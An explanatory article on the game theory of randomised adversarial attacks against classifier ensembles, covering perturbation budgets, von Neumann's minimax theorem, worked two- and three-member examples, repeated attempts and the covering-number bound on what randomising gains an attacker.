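# Randomised adversarial attacks on classifier ensembles

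## Ensembles, perturbations and mixed strategies

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "cat" to a photograph. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called *members*, that are built for the same task and used together to give each input a single label. Small changes to an input can make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who wants an ensemble to fail can choose one such change, or prepare several and draw one at random, which makes the attack randomised. The theory of these attacks comes from the mathematics of two-player games. Its central quantity is the error rate that the attacker can force, however well the defender (the ensemble's owner) sets up the ensemble.

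### Perturbations and the budget

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input that a person would hardly notice but that changes the classifier's answer. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, write it as a vector added to the input x. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input a label other than the true label y, which is assumed to stay the same. It is hard to work out which changes to an image a viewer would miss, so they cap the size of the vector, as most of the field does.

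That cap is the *budget*, written ε. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) defines it as the maximum size of the perturbation the adversary may apply to any clean data point. This size is measured with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For the CIFAR datasets of small colour images, Pinot and colleagues give 0.031 as a typical ℓ∞ budget and 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 as typical ℓ2 budgets.

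These budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.031 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.7, more than twice the largest ℓ2 budget just mentioned. A claim about worst-case loss therefore means little without both a budget and a norm.

The usual score for an attack is the *0-1 loss*, which is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, however confident the classifier is. The *expected loss* is the average of this loss over whatever is random, including the choices of both attacker and defender when both may randomise. It equals the probability of a wrong label. Papers often report accuracy under attack instead, which is 1 minus the expected loss.

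### Three ways to use several classifiers

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. Several classifiers can be combined by averaging their scores (or adding them, which gives the same winner) and taking the top label. Another method is a majority vote, in which the label chosen by the most members wins. A third is to draw one member at random for each query and return its answer. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) defines this third design, the *randomised ensemble*, by a list of probabilities, one per member, that add up to 1. These probabilities are the *member weights*, written p.

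Summing scores, taking a majority vote and drawing one member at random can give different results on the same input. Suppose three members each split a score of 1 between the right label and a wrong one. The first gives the right label 0.95 and the other two give it 0.4 each. The right label wins on total score, 1.75 to 1.25, but loses a majority vote by two to one. Under a random draw with equal weights, the ensemble errs with probability 2/3.

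Averaging and voting are deterministic, so an attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one large classifier. He can't do this if one member is drawn at random, because he doesn't know which member will be used. Another difference, noted by Pinot and colleagues, is that a vote ignores members outside the majority, whereas under sampling each member contributes in proportion to its weight, whatever the others predict.

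A randomised ensemble also takes less computation than one that averages scores, because it runs one member per query instead of all of them. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the strongest recent averaging ensembles need four to five times the computation of one model.

### Pure and mixed strategies

In game theory, a *pure strategy* is one fixed choice, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over fixed choices. The *payoff* is the number a player receives once everyone has chosen. A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses.

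*John von Neumann's game-theoretic legacy* (Simonovits, 2024) introduces the subject with matching pennies, the standard first example. Two players independently choose heads or tails. The first player wins the other's penny if the choices match and loses her own if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser would have done better by choosing the other side. If each player instead tosses a penny and accepts the result, neither can gain by doing something else, and the average payoff is zero.

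It helps to think in terms of guarantees. If the first player must announce her strategy in advance, announcing "heads" guarantees her only −1, because the opponent will answer with tails. Announcing "I will toss a fair coin" guarantees her an average of 0. The announcement reveals the odds but not how the coin will land, and that remaining secret is where all the benefit of randomising comes from. (Simonovits adds that such a model is only relevant if the game is played many times or by many players, a condition that a deployed classifier answering a stream of queries will usually meet.)

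Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that something similar holds in general. Let M(p, q) be the expected payoff to a player who uses the mixed strategy q against an opponent who uses p. If the game is zero-sum and each player has a finite list of pure strategies, then

$$\max_q \min_p M(p,q) \;=\; \min_p \max_q M(p,q) \;=\; \lambda .$$

On the left, the q-player commits to a mixture first and the opponent replies knowing it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The left side cannot exceed the right in any game, because knowing the other player's plan before replying cannot hurt. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when both players may mix, so committing first is no disadvantage. With pure strategies the gap can be as wide as the payoffs allow, as in matching pennies, where the left side is −1 and the right is +1. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's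 Minimax Theorem* adds that each player has a mixed strategy that achieves the common value λ, called the *game value*.

### Two members, two perturbations

The attacker and the defender of an ensemble play a game of this kind, with the loss as the attacker's payoff. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) defines a *single attack*, which is a pure strategy, as one perturbation v within the budget, and a *randomised attack* as a probability distribution q over single attacks. Every perturbation that the attacker might draw must respect the budget, not just their average. The defender's pure strategies are the ensemble members, and the defender's mixed strategies are the member weights.

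Suppose perturbation a fools only member 1 of a two-member ensemble, and perturbation b fools only member 2. An attacker who commits to either perturbation can guarantee a classification loss of only 0, because the defender can answer with the member it doesn't fool. If the attacker chooses between them with a fair coin, either member is wrong half the time, which guarantees an expected loss of 1/2. A biased coin guarantees less, since the defender can answer with the member that the attacker targets less often. A defender who picks each member with probability 1/2 holds the expected loss to at most 1/2 under any attack, so the value of the game is 1/2. This is matching pennies with the payoffs −1 and +1 relabelled as 0 and 1.

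*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with actual classifiers. Inputs lie on a line, and the attacker may move each by at most 1. Half of the data is at 0 with the label −1, and the other half has the label +1 and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The two classifiers are f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2, and each predicts +1 where its value is positive. Moving the point at 0 to the left fools f₁ and moving it to the right fools f₂, so attacking that point is exactly the game above.

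The attacker can, however, move the points at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers wrongly predict −1. A perturbation within the budget that fools every member of the ensemble is a *common perturbation*, and randomising between the classifiers does not help the defender against it. Under attack, each classifier alone has a loss of 1. Drawing between them with equal weights reduces the loss to 3/4, because the loss is 1 on the half of the data that has a common perturbation and 1/2 on the rest.

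Von Neumann's theorem requires finite lists of strategies. A ball of radius ε contains infinitely many perturbations, but the theorem still applies to a finite ensemble under the 0-1 loss because the losses from a single attack depend only on which members it fools. That set is the attack's *loss pattern*, and with n members there are at most 2ⁿ patterns. Dbouk and Shanbhag make this reduction explicit by writing each pattern as a string of zeros and ones. The expected loss of a single attack against weights p is the sum of the weights of the members it fools. The single attack with the largest such sum is the *best response* to p.

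Whether a game of this type calls for a mixed strategy depends on its payoffs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports payoffs for a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose between a defended and an undefended model. On CIFAR10, the solution was pure, with both players choosing the defended model, and the attack reduced accuracy by 29.47%. On ImageNet, the solution was mixed, with the attacker choosing the defended model with probability 0.947 and the defender choosing it with probability 0.785. The expected loss of accuracy was 36.07%.

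### Three members in the plane

Two members are too few to show everything that can happen, and real image classifiers are too complicated to check by hand. A three-member example in the plane is small enough to verify with a pocket calculator. The input sits at the origin and all three members label it correctly. The attacker adds a perturbation v = (v_x, v_y) whose ℓ2 length may not exceed 1, so the budget is a disc of radius 1. The members fail as follows:

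- Member 1 errs when v_x ≥ 0.7.
- Member 2 errs when v_y ≥ 0.6.
- Member 3 errs when v_x ≤ −0.9.

The three members thus have straight decision boundaries at distances 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 from the input. All three boundaries cut the disc, so the attacker can fool any member on its own. The remaining question is which members he can fool with the same perturbation.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Members fooled |
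|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 1 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 2 |
| A = (0.7, 0.6) | 0.922 | 1 and 2 |
| B = (−0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 3 |
| (−0.9, 0.6) | 1.082 (over budget) | 2 and 3 |

Attack A is at the corner where the error regions of members 1 and 2 meet. Its length is √(0.49 + 0.36) = √0.85 ≈ 0.922, which is within the perturbation budget. Attack B goes straight to the boundary of member 3.

No attack within the budget fools member 3 together with another member, so no single perturbation fools the whole ensemble. Fooling members 1 and 3 together would require contradictory values of v_x, which is impossible with any budget. A large enough budget would allow an attack to fool both members 2 and 3, but this requires v_x ≤ −0.9 and v_y ≥ 0.6. The squared length of the perturbation is then at least 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, so its length is at least √1.17 ≈ 1.082, which exceeds the budget.

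The attacker has no use for the first two rows of the table, because A fools everything that either of them fools. This leaves two attacks worth considering: A, with the loss pattern {1, 2}, and B, with the pattern {3}. How much loss they cause depends on how the defender uses the members, since A by itself is enough to defeat a majority vote but leaves a randomised ensemble some chance of answering with member 3. (For an ensemble that averages scores, the three conditions don't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on the scores as well.)

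The example is also sensitive to the budget, as real ensembles can be. At ε = 0.91 the attacker could still fool each member separately but no two together, because A would be out of reach. At ε = 1.09 the attacker could fool members 2 and 3 with one perturbation. Switching to the ℓ∞ norm at a budget of 1 would also allow this, because (−0.9, 0.6) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.9.

### Where the idea came from

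Game models of classification developed around spam and malware, where attackers were already randomising. Spammers padded their messages with random dictionary words, and malware authors hid known exploits among random strings. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) observed that existing game models still had both sides making deterministic choices. In their own model, each player picks a probability distribution. The classifier is drawn from one and the manipulated data from the other. Each player has a separate cost function, so the game is not zero-sum in general, and an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own) is guaranteed only under extra conditions.

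In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) also gave the two sides different objectives. Their attacker gains a reward for each attack and is penalised if detected, while their defender tries to limit both missed attacks and false alarms. They found that the defender must randomise the classification rule, and showed that the game, though not zero-sum, is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

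Dritsoula and colleagues object that assuming the attacker's goals are exactly opposed to the defender's is too pessimistic and leads to poor defences. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict what a spammer will do, but much weaker if the aim is to bound the worst-case loss, because the bound has to hold for attackers with any motive, including one who only wants to cause errors.

The version for sets of classifiers is due to Perdomo and Singer. They start from a finite set C of classifiers that are already trained and fully known to the attacker, and ask for the randomised attack that solves

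$$\max_q \min_{c \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(c,\, x+v,\, y)\right].$$

The attacker wants the distribution over perturbations that does the most damage to the ensemble member that withstands it best. Researchers described this as a basic question that nobody had yet addressed, and they computed such attacks by finding a sequence of best responses.

Later work allowed the defender to choose from an infinite family of classifiers, where von Neumann's theorem no longer applies directly. Meunier and colleagues proved that the two sides of the minimax equation are still equal in this setting if the loss is bounded and meets mild regularity conditions, although the defender may only be able to approach the best mixture, not reach it. Research on randomised classifiers continues. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi,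 Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a security workshop held that June, lists classifier randomisation among its keywords.

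## Deciding which worst case applies

The option to randomise can't hurt an attacker, but it often doesn't help. How much it helps depends on what the defender has already fixed when the attacker chooses, and on how much of that the attacker knows. In the three-member example, the worst-case expected loss can be 0, 1/2, 2/3 or 1 depending on these two conditions, even with the same members and budget. Anyone who measures or certifies an ensemble therefore has to establish both conditions before looking for attacks.

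### Fixed and known weights

Suppose the defender draws a member for each query with weights p, and the attacker knows p. The attacker draws the single attack v_j with probability q_j. Because the two draws are independent,

$$\begin{aligned} M(p,q) &= \sum_j q_j\, M(p,v_j) \\ &\le \max_j M(p,v_j). \end{aligned}$$

The expected loss is linear in the attack distribution, by the first line. The second line holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. So at least one attack in the mixture does as well as the whole mixture, and the attacker gains nothing by randomising.

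The proof works for any loss, any norm and any number of members, but it assumes that the weights don't change in response to the attack and that each v_j is within the budget on its own. If either assumption fails, or if the attacker doesn't know p, randomising may help the attacker.

The same argument covers an ensemble that takes a majority vote or averages scores, since such an ensemble is a single classifier. Under the 0-1 loss, a randomised attack on it succeeds with the probability of drawing a perturbation that works. Randomising therefore gives the attacker no advantage over always using one perturbation that works, and if no such perturbation exists, a randomised attack fails too.

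(A randomised attack is different from a randomised search. Attack programs often start from several random points and keep the best perturbation they find, as Meunier and colleagues did with five restarts in their final evaluation. What comes out is still a single attack.)

Meunier and colleagues proved a general version of the result for a whole distribution of data and a possibly infinite family of classifiers. The usual attacker moves each input to one point, while their randomised attacker may spread each input over the ball of radius ε around it. According to their Proposition 2, the two attackers are equally powerful against any fixed distribution over classifiers. An optimal randomised attack uses only perturbations that each maximise the loss on their own, so against known weights it only chooses among equally good perturbations. They add in Remark 3 that a deterministic best response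 always exists.

Their proof requires a loss that is bounded, non-negative and upper semi-continuous, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at points approaching it. The 0-1 loss qualifies if the classifier's score is continuous and an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. For one input and a finite ensemble these conditions don't matter, because the loss takes only finitely many values, so some perturbation reaches the largest.

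The general result settled how the randomised attacker relates to the usual one. Earlier work had described the randomised attacker by a *Markov kernel*, a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over its perturbed versions, but technical problems about which averages are well defined had obscured the link. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares four definitions of worst-case loss against a fixed classifier. The attacker may pick the worst perturbation for each input, apply a deterministic map, use a Markov kernel, or choose any new data distribution reachable without moving any probability further than ε. All four definitions give the same value when the loss is upper semi-continuous. For a classifier with two labels under the 0-1 loss, a mild condition on the set of inputs that receive each label is enough.

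Linearity also lets evaluators check their search for the best response to known weights: if a randomised attack beats the supposed best response, the search has failed somewhere. This happened in Perdomo and Singer's results for five ImageNet networks. Their approximate best response to equal weights left the networks with a mean accuracy of 16.2%, while their randomised attack left 15.12%. The mean accuracy equals the accuracy of a member drawn uniformly at random, so for every image some single attack must do at least as well as the randomised one, and on some images the approximate search missed it.

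Pinot and colleagues let only the defender randomise, on the grounds that nobody had yet designed an efficient randomised attack. In their evaluation of mixtures, the attacker knew the exact weights, so by linearity a randomised attack would have done no better than a deterministic one. Knowing the weights also let the researchers compute the expected accuracy exactly. Earlier evaluations had estimated it by repeated sampling, which can bias the attack if the sample is too small.

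### Who commits first

An attacker has a reason to randomise if the defender picks a member after seeing the attack distribution, or if the attacker doesn't know the weights and wants a guarantee that holds for all of them. Both cases lead to the same calculation, because the worst weighting for the attacker puts all the weight on the member that his attack fools least often.

Three quantities need to be kept apart. Write ℓ(c, v) for the 0-1 loss of member c under the single attack v.

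- **max over v of min over c of ℓ(c, v).** The attacker commits to a single attack and the defender replies with a member. On one input this is 1 if a common perturbation exists and 0 otherwise.
- **λ, the game value.** The attacker commits to a distribution over single attacks and the defender replies with a member.
- **max over v of M(p, v).** The defender commits to the weights p and the attacker replies with a best response.

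For every choice of p, they stand in this order:

$$\max_v \min_c \ell(c,v) \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \max_v M(p,v).$$

The left inequality holds because a single attack is a randomised attack that puts all its probability on that attack. The right inequality holds because an attacker who knows the weights in advance does at least as well as one who doesn't, and by linearity needs only a single attack. The right inequality becomes an equality for the best weights, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

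In Meunier and colleagues' line example, a defender who knows that the attacker always moves the point at 0 to the right can reduce the total loss from 3/4 to 1/2 by using f₁ alone. If the attacker instead flips a coin to choose between left and right, the loss stays at 3/4. Meunier and colleagues conclude that an attacker who must choose before seeing the classifier should randomise.

Pinot and colleagues connect this order of moves with *transferable attacks*, which are meant to work on many classifiers, including ones the attacker hasn't seen. In the game they studied, neither side randomises and the attacker is penalised for perturbing inputs. An attack built to work against any classifier then always has a strictly lower payoff than the attacker could get by replying to the defender's choice. This result doesn't carry over to the game without penalties in which both sides may randomise.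 Meunier and colleagues proved an equality for that game which implies that the attacker loses nothing by committing first.

Uncertainty about the weights doesn't by itself justify randomising. An attacker who wants to maximise the expected loss under his beliefs about the weights can do so with a single attack. The loss is linear in both p and q, so he can average the possible weights according to his beliefs and treat the result as known. In the three-member example, an attacker who thinks each member equally likely should use attack A, which fools members 1 and 2, and expect to succeed with probability 2/3. He needs to mix attacks only if he wants to guarantee a minimum expected loss even if his beliefs are wrong.

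The order of moves also matters less when the defender has more classifiers to choose from. In the line example, a classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half of the data under any attack, compared with 3/4 for the random draw between f₁ and f₂. The attacker can guarantee an error rate of at least 1/2 by moving the points at −1 and 1 to 0, where the two labels become indistinguishable. So the defender loses nothing by committing first and doesn't need to randomise. Pydi and Jog proved that an equilibrium with one deterministic classifier always exists for two-label problems in ordinary Euclidean space if the defender may assign labels to regions in any way. The owner of an ensemble can choose only from a finite list of members, so such a classifier is usually unavailable.

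### The three-member example under each rule

In the three-member example, most of the rules require only the loss patterns, which are {1, 2} for attack A and {3} for attack B. Averaging also requires scores. Let each member's score be the distance to its decision boundary, positive on the correct side, which gives 0.7 − v_x, 0.6 − v_y and 0.9 + v_x.

| Rule | Worst-case expected loss | Attack that achieves it |
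|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 0 | none succeeds |
| Majority vote | 1 | A |
| Any one member alone, known to the attacker | 1 | A or B, depending on the member |
| Random draw with equal weights | 2/3 | A |
| Random draw with the best weights | 1/2 | A or B |
| Member chosen last, against a single attack | 0 | none succeeds |
| Member chosen last, against a randomised attack | 1/2 | A and B, each with probability 1/2 |

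With averaging, the terms in v_x cancel and the summed score is 2.2 − v_y. Since v_y can't exceed 1, the sum never drops below 1.2, so the ensemble is always right and its worst-case loss is 0. This result depends on how the members' scores are scaled. Multiplying member 1's score by ten would leave its labels unchanged, but the sum would become 8.5 − 9v_x − v_y. The perturbation (0.99, 0.11), which is within the budget, would then bring the sum down to −0.52, and the worst-case loss would be 1. None of the other rows would change.

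The best weights give member 3 a probability of 1/2 and divide the rest between members 1 and 2 in any proportion. Every attack within the budget then succeeds with probability at most 1/2. An attacker who chooses A or B with equal probability fools each member half the time, so no choice of member brings the loss below 1/2. Together, these bounds prove that λ is 1/2.

However, the coin flip is a poor attack on the uniform draw. It succeeds with probability 2/3 when it lands on A and 1/3 when it lands on B, which averages 1/2, while always using A succeeds with probability 2/3. An evaluator who ran the equilibrium attack against the uniform draw and called the result the worst case would understate the loss by 1/6.

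Perdomo and Singer measured the same trade-off on five linear classifiers for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The best single attack against a uniformly drawn classifier left a mean accuracy of 12%, but the most resistant classifier still had 30%. Their randomised attack left a slightly higher mean, 13.4%, but reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 16.8%. Randomising therefore lowered the attacker's average loss inflicted by 1.4 percentage points and raised the minimum loss guaranteed against every classifier by 13.2 points.

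An attack designed for one rule may be weak under another. The perturbation (0, 1) lowers the summed score as much as the budget allows, but it fools only member 2, so it succeeds with probability 1/3 against a uniform draw. When Perdomo and Singer attacked the average of the digit classifiers and applied the resulting perturbations to the separate members, the mean accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 12% for the best response. Testing a randomised ensemble with attacks on its average can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

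### Does anyone really choose last?

An obvious objection to λ is that no real defender sees the attack distribution and then picks a member for each input. A service that runs a randomised ensemble sets its weights long before the attack arrives. If the defender never moves second, it isn't clear why anyone should compute λ.

The value λ also describes a situation that does occur. By the minimax theorem, it equals the defender's loss under the best weights when the defender announces them and the attacker replies with the strongest single attack. The case where the attacker commits first is mainly useful in the proof, because the attacker's distribution shows that no weights can do better.

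Dritsoula and colleagues study a game in which both sides have an incentive to be unpredictable. They argue that the defender has good reason to consider the equilibrium strategy even if she doubts that the attacker is rational. In a zero-sum game, this is because the best weights limit every attacker to λ, including one who chooses badly.

The objection does hold against a careless use of λ. For an ensemble whose weights are already set, λ is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In the example, the uniform draw has a worst-case loss of 2/3, even though other weights would reduce it to 1/2. Computing λ separately for each input adds another problem, because the best weights may differ between inputs and a deployed ensemble normally uses one set for all of them.

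An owner who has published or fixed the weights should report the largest M(p, v), and one who can still change them should compute λ to see what is achievable. Keeping the weights secret doesn't justify reporting less than λ, since an attacker can guarantee λ with a randomised attack without knowing them. It might justify reporting less than the largest M(p, v), but only while the weights stay secret. Perdomo and Singer assume an attacker with full knowledge of the members, partly because certification against a worst-case attacker requires it and partly because practitioners often use ready-made classifiers that attackers can download too.

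### Limiting only the average size

All of this assumes that every perturbation the attacker might draw is within the budget. Some work on robustness limits only the average size of the perturbation, and randomising can then help the attacker even against a single deterministic classifier.

Suppose an input is at distance 1 from the decision boundary and the average perturbation size can be at most 0.5. A single perturbation of size 0.5 never reaches the boundary, so its loss is 0. But the attacker can flip a coin to decide whether to move the input by 1 or leave it alone, which gives an average size of 0.5 and an expected loss of 1/2. The linearity argument fails because the attacker couldn't use the successful perturbation every time without exceeding the limit on average size.

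Let g(r) be the highest expected loss from a single attack of size at most r. An attacker who mixes two sizes can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph of g. The highest expected loss he can cause with an average budget ε is therefore the height at ε of the *concave envelope* of g, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below g. For a single boundary at distance 1, g is 0 below r = 1 and 1 from there on, so the envelope is the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) followed by a flat stretch, which gives 1/2 at ε = 0.5.

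The three-member ensemble with equal weights works the same way. A loss of 1/3 first becomes possible at size 0.6, and a loss of 2/3 at size 0.922, the length of A. The envelope runs straight from the origin to A's point, passing above the step at 0.6. No single attack of size 0.5 fools any member, but an attacker with an average budget of 0.5 can use A with probability 0.542 and do nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.362.

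Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a formula that produces the same answers. Their tutorial measures the change to a data distribution by the *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. For one input, their duality theorem becomes

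$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\; \Big\{ \gamma\,\varepsilon + \max_v \big[\ell(v) - \gamma \lVert v\rVert\big] \Big\},$$

where ℓ(v) is the loss under perturbation v and γ acts as a price per unit of movement. For the boundary at distance 1, the inner maximum is 1 − γ up to γ = 1 and 0 beyond it. The total is smallest at γ = 1, where it equals 0.5. At that price the attacker gains exactly as much by moving the input as by leaving it alone, which is why he is willing to mix.

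With many inputs, the attacker gets most of the benefit by choosing which inputs to attack. If three inputs each lie at distance 1 from the boundary and the average budget is 0.5, the total budget is 1.5. The attacker can then push one input across with certainty and another with probability 1/2, for an average loss of 1/2. Without randomising, he can push only one across, for an average loss of 1/3. Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat the loss from moving each observation to a single new place as a lower bound on the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that if a worst-case distribution exists for N observations, there is one on at most N + 1 points. Only one input needs to be split between two places, so under the 0-1 loss randomising adds at most 1/N to that lower bound.

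Penalising perturbations has a different effect from limiting their average size. Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker either for the share of inputs changed, as a stand-in for a limit on queries, or for the expected size of the changes, and they also keep the hard cap. Both penalties, like the loss, are linear in the attack distribution, so against a fixed classifier the best single attack is again as good as any mixture.

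As Meunier and colleagues point out, a limit on the average perturbation differs from the usual limit, under which no input may move by more than ε. An average limit of ε allows every attack that a hard limit of ε allows, as well as others, so an upper bound proved for the average limit also holds for the hard one, though it may be loose. An attack that succeeds under the average limit doesn't show that one can succeed under the hard limit unless it moves every input by at most ε.

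### Repeated attempts

The expected loss describes one query. Many attackers can try several times, so it matters whether the ensemble draws a new member for each query or draws one at the start and keeps it.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) explains why success has to be counted per submission. An altered input may receive the right label on one draw and a wrong one on the next, so it makes no sense to call the input itself adversarial. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time an input is submitted, so there is no need to distinguish the input from the submission.

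If an ensemble with fresh draws labels an altered input correctly with probability s, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability s^N. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares this with a classifier whose randomness is drawn once and then fixed, so repeating the input always gives the same label. The paper concludes that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than a deterministic one.

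That holds for an attacker who keeps submitting the same input, but the reverse can be true for one who varies their attacks. The table gives the probability of at least one success in two attempts on the three-member example with equal weights.

| Two attempts | One member drawn and kept | Fresh draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| A, then B | 1 | 7/9 |

If the attacker repeats A, a defender who keeps her draw does better than one who draws afresh. But A followed by B always succeeds against a kept draw, because any member that survives A falls to B. Against fresh draws, the attacker's best plan is to use A twice, which succeeds with probability 8/9 because it fails only if member 3 is drawn both times. With fresh draws, the best weights reduce the attacker's chance of success over two attempts to 3/4, but no weights help a defender who keeps her draw.

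Repetition can also remove the attacker's need to randomise. Suppose he doesn't know the weights, and members 1 and 2 together have weight w. If the defender draws a new member for each query, using the same weights both times, A followed by B fails with probability (1 − w)w, which is at most 1/4. This fixed sequence therefore succeeds with probability at least 3/4, the same success rate the attacker can achieve against the defender's best weights.

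An attacker may care more about the long-run share of errors than about a single success. *A Research Agenda* (2019) notes that an attacker who finds one mistake in a fixed deterministic model can repeat it indefinitely. Against a random model, he has to estimate an error rate for each input he has tried, then decide whether to keep using the best one or search for a better one. In the three-member example, if the defender draws one member and keeps it, an attacker who sees the answers can try A once, stay with A if it works and switch to B if it doesn't, so every answer from the second query on is wrong. If the defender instead draws a new member for each query, with equal weights, A causes an error two times in three, however long the attacker continues.

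The expected loss per query is therefore a fair long-run measure for an ensemble that draws a new member for each query. If the ensemble draws only once per user, session or deployment, the attacker soon knows which member it faces, and the row of the earlier table with a loss of 1 applies.

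## When randomising helps on one input, and by how much

An attacker who commits before the defender picks a member can guarantee an expected loss of λ by randomising, whereas a single perturbation guarantees a loss of 1 if it fools every member and 0 otherwise. The gap on a given input depends on which groups of members he can fool with the same perturbation. Once he knows those groups, he can find λ exactly by solving a small optimisation problem.

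### From perturbations to loss patterns

Only the loss patterns matter to the attacker, and an ensemble of n members has at most 2ⁿ of them. In their Lemma 1, Perdomo and Singer group altered inputs more finely, by the label each member gives, which produces at most kⁿ groups for k labels.

There are far fewer loss patterns than groups, because loss patterns don't record which wrong labels the members give. With five members and 1,000 labels, there are 10¹⁵ groups but only 32 loss patterns. Some of the 32 will be unachievable within the budget, and the attacker can ignore any pattern contained in a larger achievable one. Finding the achievable patterns can take a great deal of computation, but suppose for now that the attacker knows them all.

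Let q_S be the probability that he uses an attack with loss pattern S. Member i is then wrong with a probability equal to the sum of q_S over the patterns that contain i. He wants the smallest of these n probabilities to be as large as possible:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \; & t \\ \text{subject to } \; & \sum_{S \ni i} q_S \ge t \quad \text{for every member } i, \\ & \sum_S q_S = 1, \qquad q_S \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

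This is a *linear programme*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly if the list of patterns is short. The largest possible t is λ.

Dividing every probability by t puts the problem in a more familiar form. Write x_S for q_S / t. Each member's patterns now have a total weight of at least 1, and all the weights together add up to 1/t, so making t large means making the total weight small:

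$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \;=\; \min_{x \ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_S x_S \;:\; \sum_{S \ni i} x_S \ge 1 \text{ for every member } i \Big\}.$$

The minimum on the right is the *fractional covering number* of the members by the achievable patterns. An ordinary cover is a set of patterns that together include every member. A fractional cover gives each pattern a weight, such as one half, and for each member, the weights of the patterns that include it must add up to at least 1. If there is a member the attacker can't fool, no cover exists and λ is 0.

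In the three-member example with a budget of 1, the patterns are {1, 2} and {3}. Each needs a weight of 1, so the covering number is 2 and λ is 1/2.

The fractions matter in a more symmetrical case, where three members in the plane have straight decision boundaries, each at distance 0.4 from the input, in directions 120 degrees apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 or more can fool any two members at once with a perturbation of length 0.8 that points midway between the directions of their boundaries. No perturbation can fool all three, because its components in the three directions add up to zero, so they can't all reach 0.4.

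An ordinary cover here needs two patterns, and choosing between them with a coin flip fools each member with probability at least 1/2. Giving weight 1/2 to each of the three pairs also covers every member, with a total weight of 3/2 instead of 2. The attacker should therefore draw one of the three pairs with equal probability, which fools each member with probability 2/3.

An optimal randomised attack needs no more perturbations than the ensemble has members, so five are enough for an ensemble of five. This is because the covering problem has one constraint per member, and a linear programme of this form always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero weights than constraints.

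### The exact condition

Randomising gives the attacker a strictly better guarantee if and only if the attacker can fool each member individually within the budget, but no single perturbation within the budget fools them all.

If there is a member the attacker can't fool, the defender can answer with that member, and both guarantees are 0. If one perturbation fools every member, both are 1. In every other case, the single attack's guarantee is 0 because any one perturbation leaves some member right. The randomised attack's guarantee is above 0 because the attacker can pick a successful perturbation for each member and draw one of them at random.

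If no single perturbation fools every member, a randomised attack can't guarantee an expected loss of 1 against each of them, because every perturbation in the mixture would have to fool them all. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) similarly shows that when the ensemble's weights are fixed and all positive, the expected accuracy is 0 only when all members are wrong.

The same reasoning limits the size of the gain. When randomising helps at all,

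$$\frac{1}{n} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For the lower bound, the attacker draws uniformly from n perturbations, each chosen to fool a different member, so each member is wrong with probability at least 1/n. For the upper bound, the defender draws a member uniformly. Any one perturbation fails to fool at least one of the n members, so it succeeds with probability at most (n − 1)/n, and randomising over perturbations cannot raise that bound.

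Both bounds are attainable. If no perturbation fools more than one member, λ is exactly 1/n. If the attacker can fool every group of n − 1 members but not all n, he can pick one of the n groups uniformly at random, and λ is (n − 1)/n. With two members the bounds coincide, so any gain is exactly 1/2. With five members the gain can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

The upper bound tightens if no single perturbation fools every member of some smaller group of size j. The defender can then draw uniformly from those j members alone, which limits the loss to (j − 1)/j. For example, if there is a pair of members the attacker can't fool together, λ is at most 1/2, however many other members the ensemble has.

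An evaluator can pair this with a quick lower bound. If each member is fooled by at least one of m attacks, λ is at least 1/m. In the three-member example, both bounds equal 1/2.

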